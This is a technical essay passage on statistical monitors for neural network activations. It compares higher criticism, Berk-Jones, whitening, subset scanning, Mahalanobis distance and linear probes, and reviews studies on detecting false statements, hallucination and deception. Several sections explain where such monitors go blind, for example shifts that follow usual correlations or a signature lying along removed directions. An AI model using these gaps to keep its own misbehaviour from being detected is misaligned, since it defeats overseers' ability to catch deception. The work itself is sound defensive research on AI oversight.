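The same diagonal entries determine the detection boundary. For independent readings, the boundary is ρ*(β). Hall and Jin proved that every test fails in the limit if r is below ρ*(β) divided by the largest diagonal entry. Innovated higher criticism with b = log n succeeds if r is above ρ*(β) divided by the smallest diagonal entry. Both results ignore the first and last √n positions. When the correlation between two readings depends only on the distance between them, the two thresholds coincide and innovated higher criticism is optimal. No diagonal entry is below 1, so independent noise is the hardest case.

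The proofs assume that the correlation between readings k places apart shrinks at least as fast as k^(−λ), for some λ above 1. They also assume that the shifted readings are in random positions, which makes them so far apart that their clusters almost never overlap.

In simulations with correlated neighbours, innovated higher criticism beat whitening alone, which in turn beat ordinary higher criticism. The advantage grew with the strength of the correlation, whether positive or negative. For a neighbour correlation of 0.4 and m = √n, Hall and Jin report these total errors (false-alarm rate plus miss rate) at the best threshold for each test:

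| Readings | Higher criticism | After whitening | Innovated higher criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.201 | 0.073 | 0.033 |
| 1,000 | 0.144 | 0.035 | 0.005 |
| 2,500 | 0.098 | 0.021 | 0.002 |

The comparison between tests is more informative than the error rates themselves. For 1,000 readings, the paper reports a shift of 2.63, but its formula gives 1.86.

Very strong local correlation can help even more. When each reading is almost the same as its neighbours over a long stretch, the difference between two neighbours contains very little noise. Hall and Jin show that a test based on these differences can detect shifts that shrink as a power of n.

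### When correlated neurons shift together

The gain depends on the shifted neurons not predicting one another. Take two neurons with a correlation of 0.6. If only one shifts, by 2 standard deviations, subtracting the value predicted from the other neuron increases the shift to 2.5 standard deviations of what remains. If both shift by 2 in the same direction, the subtraction removes part of each shift and leaves only 1. If they shift in opposite directions, each shift becomes 4.

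Zhang and Wu (2018), in *Generalized Goodness-Of-Fit Tests for Correlated Data*, show the same effect with 50 readings, where the correlation between any two is one divided by the distance between them. Full recombination gives the strongest signal when three shifted readings are far apart, but when they are neighbours, their shifts partly cancel and whitening alone does better. This cancellation is a serious concern for a monitor, because neurons that normally rise together may well rise together during the unwanted behaviour too.

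Results on genetic data were less encouraging than Hall and Jin's simulations. *Gene-based Higher Criticism methods for large-scale exonic single-nucleotide polymorphism data* (He and Wu, 2011) used real genotypes from 697 people and three simulated traits, and ranked 3,205 genes by the evidence that their variants affected each trait. The original innovated higher criticism was no better than taking the smallest p-value. Half the genes had at most two variants, whereas the theory assumes a large n, and correlations decayed with distance only as an overall trend. Many variants were also rare, which made it hard to estimate the effects of all a gene's variants jointly. A version that estimated each variant's effect separately before applying the transformation ranked the causal genes best on all three traits.

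### When correlation hurts

Kotekal and Gao worked out the one-factor model for every n, m and ρ. Like Collier and colleagues, they give the total squared shift needed, up to a constant factor. For m below √n, it is of the order of

(1 − ρ) m log(1 + n/m²)

This is 1 − ρ times the amount for independent neurons, so correlation never hurts in this range. For m between √n and n − √n, the amount is

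(1 − ρ)√n + the smaller of (1 − ρ)n^(3/2)/(n − m) and 1 − ρ + ρn

For larger m, n log(1 + n/(n − m)²) replaces n^(3/2)/(n − m). With 4,096 neurons, the formulas give:

| Shifted neurons (m) | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 45 | 23 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 2,048 | 65 | 96 | 19 | 1.9 |
| 3,840 | 65 | 544 | 109 | 11 |
| 4,096 | 65 | 2,080 | 3,700 | 4,100 |

Correlation makes the change harder to find when most neurons shift together, because the change then looks like an ordinary movement of the shared factor. If 3,840 of the 4,096 neurons rise, the average rises almost as much. Subtracting the average leaves those neurons barely above zero, and the main evidence is that the other 256 seem to have fallen. If all 4,096 rise equally, subtraction removes the change entirely. The monitor then has to use the average itself, whose standard deviation is about √ρ. With ρ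 = 0.5, each neuron has to shift by roughly 0.7, compared with 0.13 if the neurons were independent.

For m between √n and n − √n, correlation helps if 1 − ρ is well below the share of neurons that don't shift. It hurts if 1 − ρ is well above that share and ρ is well above 1/√n, which is 0.016 here. If ρ is no larger than about 1/√n, correlation makes no difference for any m. These statements ignore constant factors, including the factor of √2 in the opening example.

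Kotekal and Gao's test raises an alarm if either the subtracted readings or the average is too far from normal. They show that the test can search over all values of m without losing the optimal rate.

Subtraction removes less of the change when the shifts are unequal, because the differences between them remain. *Detecting Weak Signals by Combining Small P-Values in Genetic Association Studies* describes the same pattern in simulations with correlated p-values. When effects varied in size, its decorrelated tests gained power as they combined more p-values, while the ordinary versions stayed weak. *DOT*, also about genetic studies, reports that decorrelation gains power when either the effects or the correlations become less uniform.

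### Groups and blocks

Kotekal and Gao also consider R groups of equal size, with correlation ρ within each group and none between groups. For m up to n/(4R), the monitor can subtract each group's average, and the formula for a single factor still holds. A larger signature may cover a whole group and so resemble that group's ordinary variation.

For example, suppose the layer consists of 256 groups of 16 neurons, with a correlation of 0.9 inside each group. In the worst case, all 16 shifted neurons are in one group, and the total squared shift has to be roughly 85, compared with 45 for independent neurons. If each shifted neuron is in a different group, subtraction turns a shift of 2 into one of about 6. The same correlations can therefore make the change easier or harder to find, depending on which neurons shift.

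The pattern of the shifts can help even when the noise is independent. *Large-scale inference with block structure* studies shifts that occur in blocks of consecutive readings. If the 16 shifts form four blocks of four, the required shift falls from 1.7 to about 1.0, because adding the four readings in a block doubles the shift relative to the noise. The method computes higher criticism or Berk-Jones on sums over intervals of many lengths, using only on the order of n log n intervals. In simulations with 10,000 readings and about four blocks of six, the ordinary tests had almost no power even for large shifts, while the tests on interval sums did much better.

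### What changes with real neurons

Neurons have no natural order, so the block method is useful only if the operator can find a meaningful arrangement of them. Whitening with a triangular matrix also gives different results depending on how the neurons are numbered. Full recombination with Σ⁻¹ gives the same results for any numbering because it predicts each neuron from all the others, but Hall and Jin's optimality proof doesn't cover a layer whose correlations don't decay with distance.

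Donoho and Jin add the condition that the correlations must be known or accurately estimated. With 4,096 neurons, the sample correlation matrix has no inverse unless there are more than 4,096 reference vectors, and even then the inverse can be inaccurate. On new inputs, estimation error multiplies the variance left after prediction by about B/(B − n), where n is the number of neurons and B is the number of independent reference vectors. Suppose the other neurons predict half of a neuron's variance. If the correlations were known exactly, a shift in that neuron alone would become 1.41 times as large, measured in standard deviations. With 8,192 reference vectors, estimation error cancels the whole gain. With 40,960, the shift grows by a factor of 1.34.

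The predictions also look more accurate on the reference data than they really are. With 8,192 vectors, new harmless readings would have a standard deviation of about 2 on the scale estimated from the reference data, so about 270 of the 4,096 would exceed 3, instead of five or six. Calibrating on held-out examples corrects the false-alarm rate but doesn't recover the lost sensitivity.

According to Hall and Jin, when noise behaves like a time series, estimation errors become negligible if the reference record is much longer than n^(2−β), which equals nm. For 16 neurons out of 4,096, nm is 65,536 readings. If the neurons have no order, there are more separate correlations to estimate. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of the estimated matrix makes its inverse more stable, but leaves some of the correlation in place.

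### In which coordinates is the change sparse?

Many different matrices whiten the same readings, and they treat a sparse shift differently. Nouraie and Muller (2026), in *Decorrelation Before Variable Selection*, compare three common choices for regression, where the algebra is the same:

- PCA whitening uses the principal components, the directions in which the readings vary most. Each new coordinate is generally a mixture of all the old ones.
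- ZCA whitening stays as close as possible to the original readings.
- Cholesky whitening uses a triangular matrix, as Hall and Jin do. With the right orientation, it is the only kind that always keeps a signal in the first k coordinates within the first k. To benefit, the operator would have to put the shifted neurons first, without knowing which they are.

PCA whitening can destroy the sparsity that these tests rely on. If the correlations are weak, whitening is nearly a rotation, which preserves the total length of the shift but can spread it over many coordinates. For example, sixteen shifts of 3 have a total length of 12. Spread evenly over 4,096 new coordinates, they move each one by only 0.19. Before the rotation, the number of readings above 3.5 was five standard deviations higher than expected. Afterwards, no coordinate stands out, and the sum of squares is only 1.6 standard deviations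 above its expected value. In He and Wu's study, a PCA version did well on one trait, but most of their genes had too few variants for spreading to matter much.

ZCA whitening is safer when the correlation comes from a few factors that affect the whole layer. In the one-factor model, it subtracts nearly all of the average and rescales the rest, so the 16 shifts stay on their original neurons.

An operator could also remove only the strongest factors by subtracting each vector's projection onto the first few principal components of the reference data. This needs far less data than inverting the whole matrix. With 1,000 independent reference vectors, removing one component eliminates about 90% of the variance from a factor that gives every pair of neurons a correlation of 0.01. A sparse signature usually loses little. For example, removing 100 directions spread evenly over the neurons reduces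 its squared length by 2.4% on average.

But removing those directions also removes any signature that lies along them. For example, if activations vary strongly along one direction according to whether a text is fact or fiction, and deception moves them along the same direction, removing it would hide the deception. The operator can test the removed components separately, as Kotekal and Gao do with the average. If 100 components share half of a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the Bonferroni limit for each is about 4.6 of its own standard deviations. These directions have the most normal variation, so a change along one of them would have to be large to be detected.

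Searching the features of a sparse autoencoder, instead of individual neurons, assumes that the behaviour changes a few learned features. One feature may correspond to a direction that involves every neuron. A shift of total length 8, spread evenly along such a direction, moves each neuron by only 0.125, which a search for a few shifted neurons would miss. If the noise is uncorrelated, the coordinate along that direction moves by eight standard deviations. Conversely, a shift in a few neurons may be spread over many features. The features also aren't necessarily independent of one another, and using them loses whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, unless the monitor also tests the reconstruction error.

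| Method | Where the signature must be sparse | What may hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Full whitening and recombination | Among the neurons | Shifts that follow the usual correlations; too few reference vectors |
| Removing a few factors | Among the neurons | A signature along the removed directions |
| Autoencoder features | Among the learned features | A change that the features don't represent |

Zhang and Wu state that, for full recombination, the positions of the shifts must not depend on the correlations. The transformation strengthens a shift that is sparse among the original readings, and reversing it would weaken that shift again.

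Harmless reference data can show how neurons vary together, but not in which coordinates an unknown behaviour will be sparse. An operator who can't choose between the three methods could run them all and give each a third of the permitted false-alarm rate. For a Bonferroni test on 4,096 neurons with a permitted rate of 0.1%, this raises the threshold for a single neuron only from 5.0 to 5.2 standard deviations.

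## What happened when these tests were run on neural networks?

Researchers at IBM Research Africa have been scoring neural network activations with higher criticism and Berk-Jones since about 2020. Their method, subset scanning, searches for a group of inputs and a group of neurons whose activations have more small p-values than expected by chance. It has detected tampered images and recordings, computer-generated faces, and some of the false statements given to a language model. But most of these experiments tested batches of inputs instead of single ones, and the detected changes seem to have involved hundreds of neurons.

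### How a subset scan works

The scan starts with a table of empirical p-values, with one row per input and one column per neuron. It selects some rows and columns and applies the higher criticism or Berk-Jones formula to the block of p-values where they cross, with the block's size N in place of n. For Berk-Jones, it uses the log-likelihood ratio itself, N K(u, α), where u is the share of the block's p-values below the cut-off α. The block's score is the formula's largest value over all cut-offs.

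A batch of 800 inputs has 2^800 possible groups, far too many to try. A sorting property that Daniel Neill developed for finding spatial patterns reduces this to 800 groups per cut-off. When the columns are fixed, every row contributes the same number of p-values, so the score depends only on how many rows the group has and how many small p-values they contain. The best group of k rows is therefore the k rows with the most small p-values. The scan sorts the rows by that number and scores the top row, the top two, the top three and so on.

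For example, take 100 fixed neurons, a cut-off of 0.05 and four inputs with 20, 15, 6 and 4 small p-values:

| Inputs in the group | Small p-values | Expected | Higher criticism score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 20 | 5 | 6.9 |
| Top 2 | 35 | 10 | 8.1 |
| Top 3 | 41 | 15 | 6.9 |
| All 4 | 45 | 20 | 5.7 |

The best group is the top two. The same shortcut works for choosing neurons when the inputs are fixed, so the full search alternates between them:

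1. Start with a random group of inputs and a random group of neurons.
2. Keep the neurons fixed and find the best group of inputs, trying every cut-off.
3. Keep those inputs fixed and find the best group of neurons.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the score stops rising.

Each step finds the best group exactly, but the search can still stop at a block that no single step improves, even when a better block exists. The researchers therefore run the search from several random starting points.

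### Why harmless inputs get high scores

Higher criticism and Berk-Jones normally count small p-values over the whole layer, whereas a scan can leave out neurons that would lower the score. In a harmless vector of 4,096 independent neurons, about 205 p-values fall below 0.05. That is the number chance predicts, so the ordinary higher criticism term is zero. A scan keeps the 205 and discards the rest. Among 205 neurons, chance predicts only about 10 small p-values, so the score is

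(205 − 10.25) / √(205 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 62

The alarm thresholds for the ordinary tests are therefore useless for a scan.

The search also changes which signatures the test can detect. Akinwande, Speakman and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection*, give the algorithm for a single input. For each k, it takes the k smallest p-values and puts the cut-off at the largest of them, p_(k). All k p-values then count as small, and the Berk-Jones score becomes

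k log(1/p_(k))

On harmless data, about nα p-values fall below α, so this score is roughly nα log(1/α). It is largest at α = 1/e, or about 0.37, where it reaches about 1,500 for 4,096 neurons. If 16 neurons shift by 2, the score rises by about 9, while chance variation has a standard deviation of about 31. With 800 reference inputs, no p-value can be below 1/801, so even a much larger shift in those 16 neurons raises the score by only about 10. The scan in effect counts neurons that are slightly above their usual level, which suits a broad change but not a sparse one.

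With higher criticism, the same search gives a score of √(k(1 − p_(k))/p_(k)), which depends mainly on the largest ratio k/p_(k). The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, used as an alarm, depends on the same ratio, and its detection boundary is no better than Bonferroni's. Searching over groups of neurons therefore removes higher criticism's advantage over Bonferroni at intermediate sparsity.

Wang, Neill and Chen (2022), in *Calibrated Nonparametric Scan Statistics for Anomalous Pattern Detection in Graphs*, studied this problem in networks of another kind, such as counties linked to their neighbours. There, the scan looks for a connected group with too many small p-values. They generated p-values with no anomaly present and found that the highest Berk-Jones score averaged about 132 on one type of 1,000-node random graph and 2,677 on one of the real networks. The highest scores came at the largest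 of the three cut-offs they compared, from groups that included almost every node with a small p-value. A real anomaly has to score higher than this to be detected, so the scan misses faint ones. When it does find an anomaly, it also includes many ordinary nodes.

Their remedy is to replace α in the Berk-Jones formula with α′(N, α), the share of small p-values that the best group of size N contains on average when nothing is wrong. To estimate it, they redraw every p-value at random 200 times and repeat the search each time. In their experiments, the calibrated scan identified anomalous groups more accurately than existing methods.

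The problem is worse for a layer of neurons because there are no connections to restrict the search, so any group is allowed. For a single vector, the expected share of p-values below 0.05 in the best group of up to about 205 neurons is close to 1 by chance alone, so no small group can look anomalous. A calibrated scan would raise an alarm only if the whole layer had too many small p-values, which the ordinary tests check without a search. Redrawing p-values independently would also ignore the correlations between neurons, so calibrating on held-out harmless inputs is again safer.

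### Images and recordings

The first experiments looked for adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. In *Deep Mining* (2020), Speakman, Cintas and colleagues scanned a 20-layer image classifier for signs of altered photographs. Detection improved when a larger share of the images in a batch were altered, because the alterations affected some of the same neurons in many images.

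Akinwande and colleagues tested single recordings. The attacks made speech recognition systems transcribe a phrase of the attacker's choosing, although an altered recording can be 99.9% similar to the original. The researchers used 800 clean recordings as reference data for DeepSpeech and 300 for Lingvo, and scanned four layers of each system with Berk-Jones. These are the AUROCs for telling altered recordings from clean ones:

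| System and recordings | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech, Common Voice | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| DeepSpeech, LibriSpeech | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| Lingvo, LibriSpeech | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.48 |

The best layer beat an existing detector, which had AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.93 on the two DeepSpeech tests. But an operator who has never seen the attack wouldn't know which layer to use. In the second layer, the altered LibriSpeech recordings almost always scored lower than clean ones. The p-values were one-sided, with only high activations counted as suspicious, so the attack may have lowered activations in that layer. Two-sided p-values might have made the layer useful for detection.

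The high AUROCs probably reflect a broad change. These layers contain about 130,000 to 540,000 measured values per recording, and the single-input score depends mostly on how many of them are moderately high.

Cintas, Speakman and colleagues (2021), in *Pattern Detection in the Activation Space for Identifying Synthesized Content*, compared Berk-Jones with higher criticism. They scanned the discriminator of an image generator, the part that learns during training to tell real images from generated ones. The images were handwritten digits, and the reference data were 5,000 real images. For batches, the AUROC measures how well the score separates batches that contain some generated images from batches of real ones:

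| Layer | Test | Half the batch generated | 30% generated | Single image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | Berk-Jones | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| First convolution | Higher criticism | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Second convolution | Berk-Jones | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Second convolution | Higher criticism | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Third convolution | Berk-Jones | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Third convolution | Higher criticism | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

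The tests differ most on single images in the second layer. For a single input, higher criticism gives most weight to the smallest p-values and Berk-Jones to moderately small ones, so the gap suggests that generated digits shift many neurons moderately. The ranking could be different for a sparse signature, about which this comparison provides little evidence. The researchers used only Berk-Jones in the rest of the study.

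Scanning a batch of images often works much better than scanning one. In a network that edits faces, the AUROC at the first layer was 1.00 when half the batch had been edited, 0.48 when a fifth had, and 0.23 for single images. At the third layer, the AUROC was 0.96 even for single images.

Scanning batches also worked much better than scanning single images in a study of images that people judged creative. *Towards Creativity Characterization of Generative Models via Group-based Subset Scanning* (Cintas, Das and colleagues, 2022) used a generator that produces unusual images by switching on some neurons that are normally almost inactive. For handwritten digits, Berk-Jones reached an AUROC of 0.97 when a tenth of the batch was creative, but only 0.53 for single images. For two other image sets, it reached 0.95 to 0.96 for batches and 0.60 to 0.63 for single images. This experiment is closer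 to the sparse mixture model than the others because it changed chosen neurons directly, and the single-image scan did little better than guessing. With only 250 reference samples, however, no p-value could be below 0.004.

Detecting that a batch contains anomalies is easier than picking them out. In the 2021 study, Cintas and colleagues also scanned batches of real and generated faces. When half the images in a batch were generated, 94% of those the scan selected at one of the best layers were generated, but this fell to 48% when only a tenth of the batch was generated. The scan was also slow, taking 62 seconds on a desktop computer to check one convolutional layer for a single image and about four minutes for 1,000 images. A monitor that checks every token would need something much faster, such as the ordinary tests.

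### False statements in language models

Rateike and colleagues applied subset scanning to two language models in 2023. They used short statements about cities, such as the true "Nakuru is a city in Kenya" and the false "Surrey is a city in Kenya". They ran the test on ten random batches of 800 statements, 80 of them false, and used 1,500 other true statements as reference data.

The models were BERT, with 768 neurons per layer, and OPT-6.7B, with 4,096. Both are small and old by current standards. The scans used higher criticism with ten cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.5.

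False statements raised the activations of some neurons and lowered those of others, so Rateike and colleagues tried two ways of detecting both changes. The first runs separate scans for high and low activations and flags every statement that either scan selects. The second uses two-sided p-values and scans three times, removing the selected statements before each new scan, then flags all the removed statements.

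They compared both methods with a small neural network trained on 1,739 false and 1,688 true statements about other topics, such as animals and inventions. In the table, precision is the share of flagged statements that were false, and recall is the share of false statements that the method flagged:

| Model and layer | Trained classifier: precision / recall | High and low scans: precision / recall | Three two-sided scans: precision / recall |
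|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, layer 10 | 0.10 / 0.73 | 0.09 / 0.61 | 0.11 / 0.63 |
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.13 / 0.43 | 0.07 / 0.47 | 0.09 / 0.39 |
| OPT, layer 20 | 0.33 / 0.74 | 0.45 / 0.61 | 0.16 / 0.73 |
| OPT, layer 24 | 0.27 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.42 | 0.15 / 0.69 |

Flagging statements at random would give a precision of 0.10, so every method did about as well as guessing on BERT. Rateike and colleagues take this as evidence that BERT hardly represents whether a statement is true.

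At layer 20 of OPT, the high and low scans caught about 48 of the 80 false statements and wrongly flagged about 59 of the 720 true ones, a false-alarm rate of 8%. The classifier caught about 59 of the false statements but wrongly flagged about 121 true ones, or 17%. At layer 24, the scans were more precise on average, but their precision varied widely between batches, with a standard deviation of 0.27.

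These figures do not show which method is better. The classifier flagged more statements, and a stricter threshold would have raised its precision and lowered its recall. It also wasn't trained on any statements about cities, whereas the scans had 1,500 true ones for reference. But the scans needed no false statements, and they did roughly as well as a classifier trained on more than a thousand of them. Rateike and colleagues did use labels to choose the number of two-sided scans. They kept three because that gave the best results.

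The scans improved greatly when more of the batch was anomalous. Rateike and colleagues also tested toxic sentences from the web and sentences expressing stereotypes. For OPT's layer 24, the results of the high and low scans were:

| Share of the batch | Toxic sentences: precision / recall | Stereotypes: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 / 0.43 | 0.10 / 0.38 |
| 20% | 0.32 / 0.46 | 0.27 / 0.61 |
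| 50% | 0.75 / 0.21 | 0.88 / 0.93 |

When stereotypes or toxic sentences made up 10% of a batch, the scans could barely distinguish them from the rest. At 50%, the scans found almost all the stereotypes with few errors. The share matters because a scan finds the pattern in the batch itself and needs enough examples to do so. A classifier that judges each sentence separately would have the same recall and false-alarm rate at any share. An operator watching for behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 responses would never have a batch with enough examples unless something else had already selected suspicious responses.

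The appendix compares the scoring formulas on OPT's layer 24, using batches in which at least half the sentences were anomalous. Berk-Jones usually selected somewhat larger groups in the repeated two-sided scans. When half the batch was stereotypes, three scans gave a recall of 0.81 with Berk-Jones and 0.66 with higher criticism, both at a precision of 0.54. In most other cases the two formulas gave almost equal results.

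A scan may find only part of a behaviour, as happened with the false city statements. When half the statements were false, the first two-sided scan selected a quarter of the false ones and no true ones. Once these were removed, the next scan selected another quarter, again without errors. The false statements therefore seem to fall into groups with different patterns of activation. These groups might reflect wording or subject matter as much as falsehood, since a scan selects whatever is most unusual in a batch.

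### Locating personas

The group has more recently used the same method to find where language models represent something, such as a persona. In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) scanned the 4,096 neurons in the last layer of Llama 3 8B for 14 personas covering political views, ethical theories and personality traits. The statements came from a collection written by a language model. For each persona, the reference data were statements the persona would reject, and the scan searched a mixed set of 200 statements for those the persona would agree with.

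Average precision ranged from 0.77 to 1.00, and recall from 0.76 to 1.00. Telling a persona apart from others on the same topic was harder. For example, agreeableness had a precision of only 0.42 against the other personality traits. The reference data depended on labels for the persona in question, so these results do not measure how well the method would detect a behaviour nobody had anticipated.

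In the same study, the scan selected 719 neurons for all five ethical theories, and only 15 to 57 were unique to any one theory. The four political views shared 386 selected neurons, with 84 to 227 unique to each. A classifier that used only the selected neurons did as well as one that used the whole vector, so the selected neurons are sufficient to recognise a persona, though others may carry the same information.

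### Comparison with the theory

These experiments differ from the sparse mixture problem in several ways, the first being that the behaviours seem to shift more neurons. In a layer of 4,096, a signature counts as sparse if it shifts fewer than 64. The scans for personas selected hundreds, and the first two-sided scan for false city statements selected between about 300 and 600 on average, depending on the share of false statements. These counts are only a rough guide to m, because some neurons may have been selected by chance or because they were correlated with others. But if the counts are roughly right, a sum over the whole layer would suit these behaviours better than higher criticism or Berk-Jones.

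The cut-offs were also too high to detect a sparse change in a single vector. For 16 shifted neurons on the detection boundary, the most informative cut-off is, in theory, near 0.0004. Rateike and colleagues tried none below 0.05, and with 1,500 reference statements their p-values could not fall below about 0.0007. If 16 neurons shift by 3, the number of p-values below 0.05 is only about one standard deviation higher than expected, compared with about five when the cut-off is set at a reading of 3.5. A lower cut-off would have made little difference for shifts on the boundary, because the count is less than 0.7 standard deviations above expectation at every cut-off.

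High cut-offs work much better when many inputs share a signature. Suppose a neuron shifts by only 0.5 in each of 80 false statements. About 10 of its 80 p-values should then fall below 0.05. Chance predicts four, so this one neuron gives an excess of three standard deviations. A shift of 2 would produce about 51 such p-values. A batch can therefore contain much more evidence than a single response, although the scan has to find the right statements first.

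None of these studies reports power at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, so they leave out what a monitor's operator most needs to know. A scan always returns a highest-scoring group, even if every input is harmless, so an operator also needs an alarm threshold. Precision and recall within a batch known to contain anomalies do not provide one. The AUROCs for images and recordings compare anomalous inputs with harmless ones, but they average over all thresholds. On OPT's layer 20, the scan with the best balance wrongly flagged about 8% of true statements.

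One study has tested higher criticism against a theoretical limit using language models, but it examined their text rather than their neurons. *Debiasing Watermarks for Large Language Models via Maximal Coupling* (2024) describes a watermark, a statistical pattern that a provider hides in a model's choice of words so that it can later recognise the text. Detecting it requires combining weak evidence from many tokens, only some of which carry the pattern. The paper proves that higher criticism is asymptotically optimal for this task, even when the pattern's strength is unknown. In simulations and on text from language models, however, the advantage seemed to appear only slowly as the text grew longer, much as it does for large n in the theory of sparse mixtures.

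No published study appears to have compared the power of these tests with the detection boundary on a language model's activations. A researcher could do this without much difficulty by recording activations on harmless inputs, adding a shift of known size to m randomly chosen neurons, and measuring how often each test raises an alarm at a fixed false-alarm rate. Varying m and the size of the shift would show how far correlated neurons and estimated p-values move the practical limit from the theoretical one. Researchers would still need labelled examples of deception, or of any other real behaviour, to find out whether it has such a sparse signature.

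## When would a trained probe or a whole-layer test do better?

Labelled examples of the unwanted behaviour can make it much easier to detect. If the 16 shifted neurons of the running example each move by 1 standard deviation, then at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a probe that points exactly along the shift catches 82% of cases, while a test that has to search for the shift without labels catches at most 1.2%. But a probe can lose this advantage entirely if it learned a different behaviour from the one that occurs.

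### One shift, three monitors

A linear probe gives each neuron a weight and adds up the weighted readings. If the neurons are independent and the squares of the weights add up to 1, the score has a standard deviation of 1 on harmless data. The best probe for this shift puts a weight of 1/4 on each of the 16 neurons and zero on the rest, so the shift raises its score by 16 × 1/4 = 4. For m neurons that each shift by μ, the increase is μ√m, which is the length of the shift as a vector. For any other probe, the increase is that length times the cosine of the angle between the probe's weight vector and the shift, so in this example a probe with a cosine of 0.5 has an increase of 2.

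The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a whole activation vector lies from the average harmless one:

D² = (x − x̄)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − x̄)

Here x̄ and S are the mean and covariance matrix of the reference data, so a deviation counts for less in directions where harmless activations vary a lot. For independent neurons, D² is the sum of the squared standardised readings. The shift raises this sum by mμ²/√(2n) standard deviations, or about 0.2.

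A shift of 1 is below a sparse test's detection boundary of about 1.7, and the expected excess of small p-values is at most about 0.24 standard deviations, whatever the cut-off.

| Monitor | Increase, in standard deviations | Power at a 0.1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Probe exactly along the shift | 4.0 | 82% |
| Probe with a cosine of 0.5 | 2.0 | 14% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.18 | 0.2% |
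| Sparse test at its best cut-off | 0.24 | at most 1.2% |

The ceiling of 1.2% follows from the same variance argument as the earlier limits on power.

### How accurate does the probe have to be?

The next table gives the shift length each monitor needs to catch half of all cases at a 0.1% false-alarm rate. An exact probe needs a length of 3.1, however many neurons share the shift. The fourth column gives the minimum cosine a probe needs to match the better of the two untargeted tests.

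| Shifted neurons (m) | Length needed by Bonferroni | Length needed by Mahalanobis | Cosine at which a probe does as well | Labelled examples for such a probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 16.9 | 0.61 | 98 |
| 4 | 8.1 | 16.9 | 0.38 | 11 |
| 16 | 13.2 | 16.9 | 0.23 | 2 |
| 64 | 21.9 | 16.9 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 4,096 | 93 | 16.9 | 0.18 | 1 |

Berk-Jones would need somewhat shorter shifts than Bonferroni in the rows for 16 and 64 neurons, but this does not change the overall picture.

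The last column assumes the simplest way to train a probe, which is to average the activations of N labelled cases and subtract the harmless mean. The noise left in that average has a length of about √(n/N), so for a shift of length L

cosine ≈ L / √(L² + n/N)

For the shift of length 4 in the opening example, about 85 labelled cases give a cosine of 0.5, and about 1,100 give 0.9. A probe needs much less training when the shift is long enough for an untargeted test to catch it half the time. If 16 neurons shift, two labelled cases are enough for the probe to do better than Bonferroni.

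This calculation favours the probe by assuming that every case of the behaviour shifts the same neurons by the same amount. It also assumes that the neurons are independent and that their mean activity in harmless cases is known precisely. Even so, it suggests that an operator with a few good examples of a behaviour should train a probe for it.

An untargeted test does better than a trained probe when the labelled examples give the probe a direction unrelated to the behaviour's signature. Two unrelated directions in a layer of 4,096 neurons typically have a cosine of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. A probe with that cosine would need a shift of length 198 to catch half the cases. A Bonferroni test would detect a shift of 5 in one neuron about half the time, whatever behaviour caused it. A sparse test is therefore most useful when the signature is concentrated in very few neurons and resembles nothing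 that anyone has labelled.

### Are real signatures sparse and faint?

Studies of real networks can support three claims: that a few neurons are enough to predict a behaviour, that only a few neurons change, and that each changes only slightly. Only the last two are relevant to the theory of sparse mixtures.

The best-known evidence concerns hallucination, when a model makes up facts. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on neurons in the feed-forward parts of six language models, using an L1 penalty, which pushes most of a classifier's weights to exactly zero. Only between 0.01 and 0.35 of every thousand neurons kept a non-zero weight. Classifiers using these neurons predicted whether answers to trivia questions were made up, with 70% to 84% accuracy, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers using equally many random neurons.

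In Gemma 3 4B, the classifier kept about 35 of 348,160 neurons. A random set of 35 would include one of them only about once in 300 draws, yet classifiers using random sets were right 62% of the time. If made-up and correct answers were equally common in the test data, guessing would be right 50% of the time, so many other neurons must also carry some of the signal.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested this more directly. They repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B with stricter labels, using only questions that the model got right all ten times or wrong all ten times. The classifiers kept four to ten neurons and again predicted well, with an AUROC of 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.81 on trivia, but only 0.63 on a third set.

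But 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation stronger than 0.7, positive or negative, with at least one neuron that the classifier had left out. An L1 penalty tends to keep one member of such a group and drop the others, because they add little to the prediction. If a thousand neurons rose together during a hallucination, the classifier might still keep only a handful. When Cavus and colleagues refitted the classifier on resampled data, it chose partly different neurons each time. With a penalty that spreads weight over correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the original selection ranked among the top neurons.

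The selected neurons also depend on the subject. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained the same kind of classifier in six domains on five models. The average AUROC was 0.783 when the classifiers were tested on the domain they were trained on and 0.563 on a different one. Gao and colleagues' classifiers, by contrast, carried over from trivia to biomedical questions. The results may differ because Vaddi and Vaddi counted any wrong answer as a hallucination, even when the task was to judge the sentiment of financial news or find a security flaw in code, and errors on such different tasks may have little in common.

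Research on deception and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules) describes broader changes. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained probes to tell whether a model was arguing for a wrong answer. They then removed the probe's direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until the probes did no better than chance. They found about 20 directions related to deception in a model with three billion parameters and nearly 100 in some larger ones.

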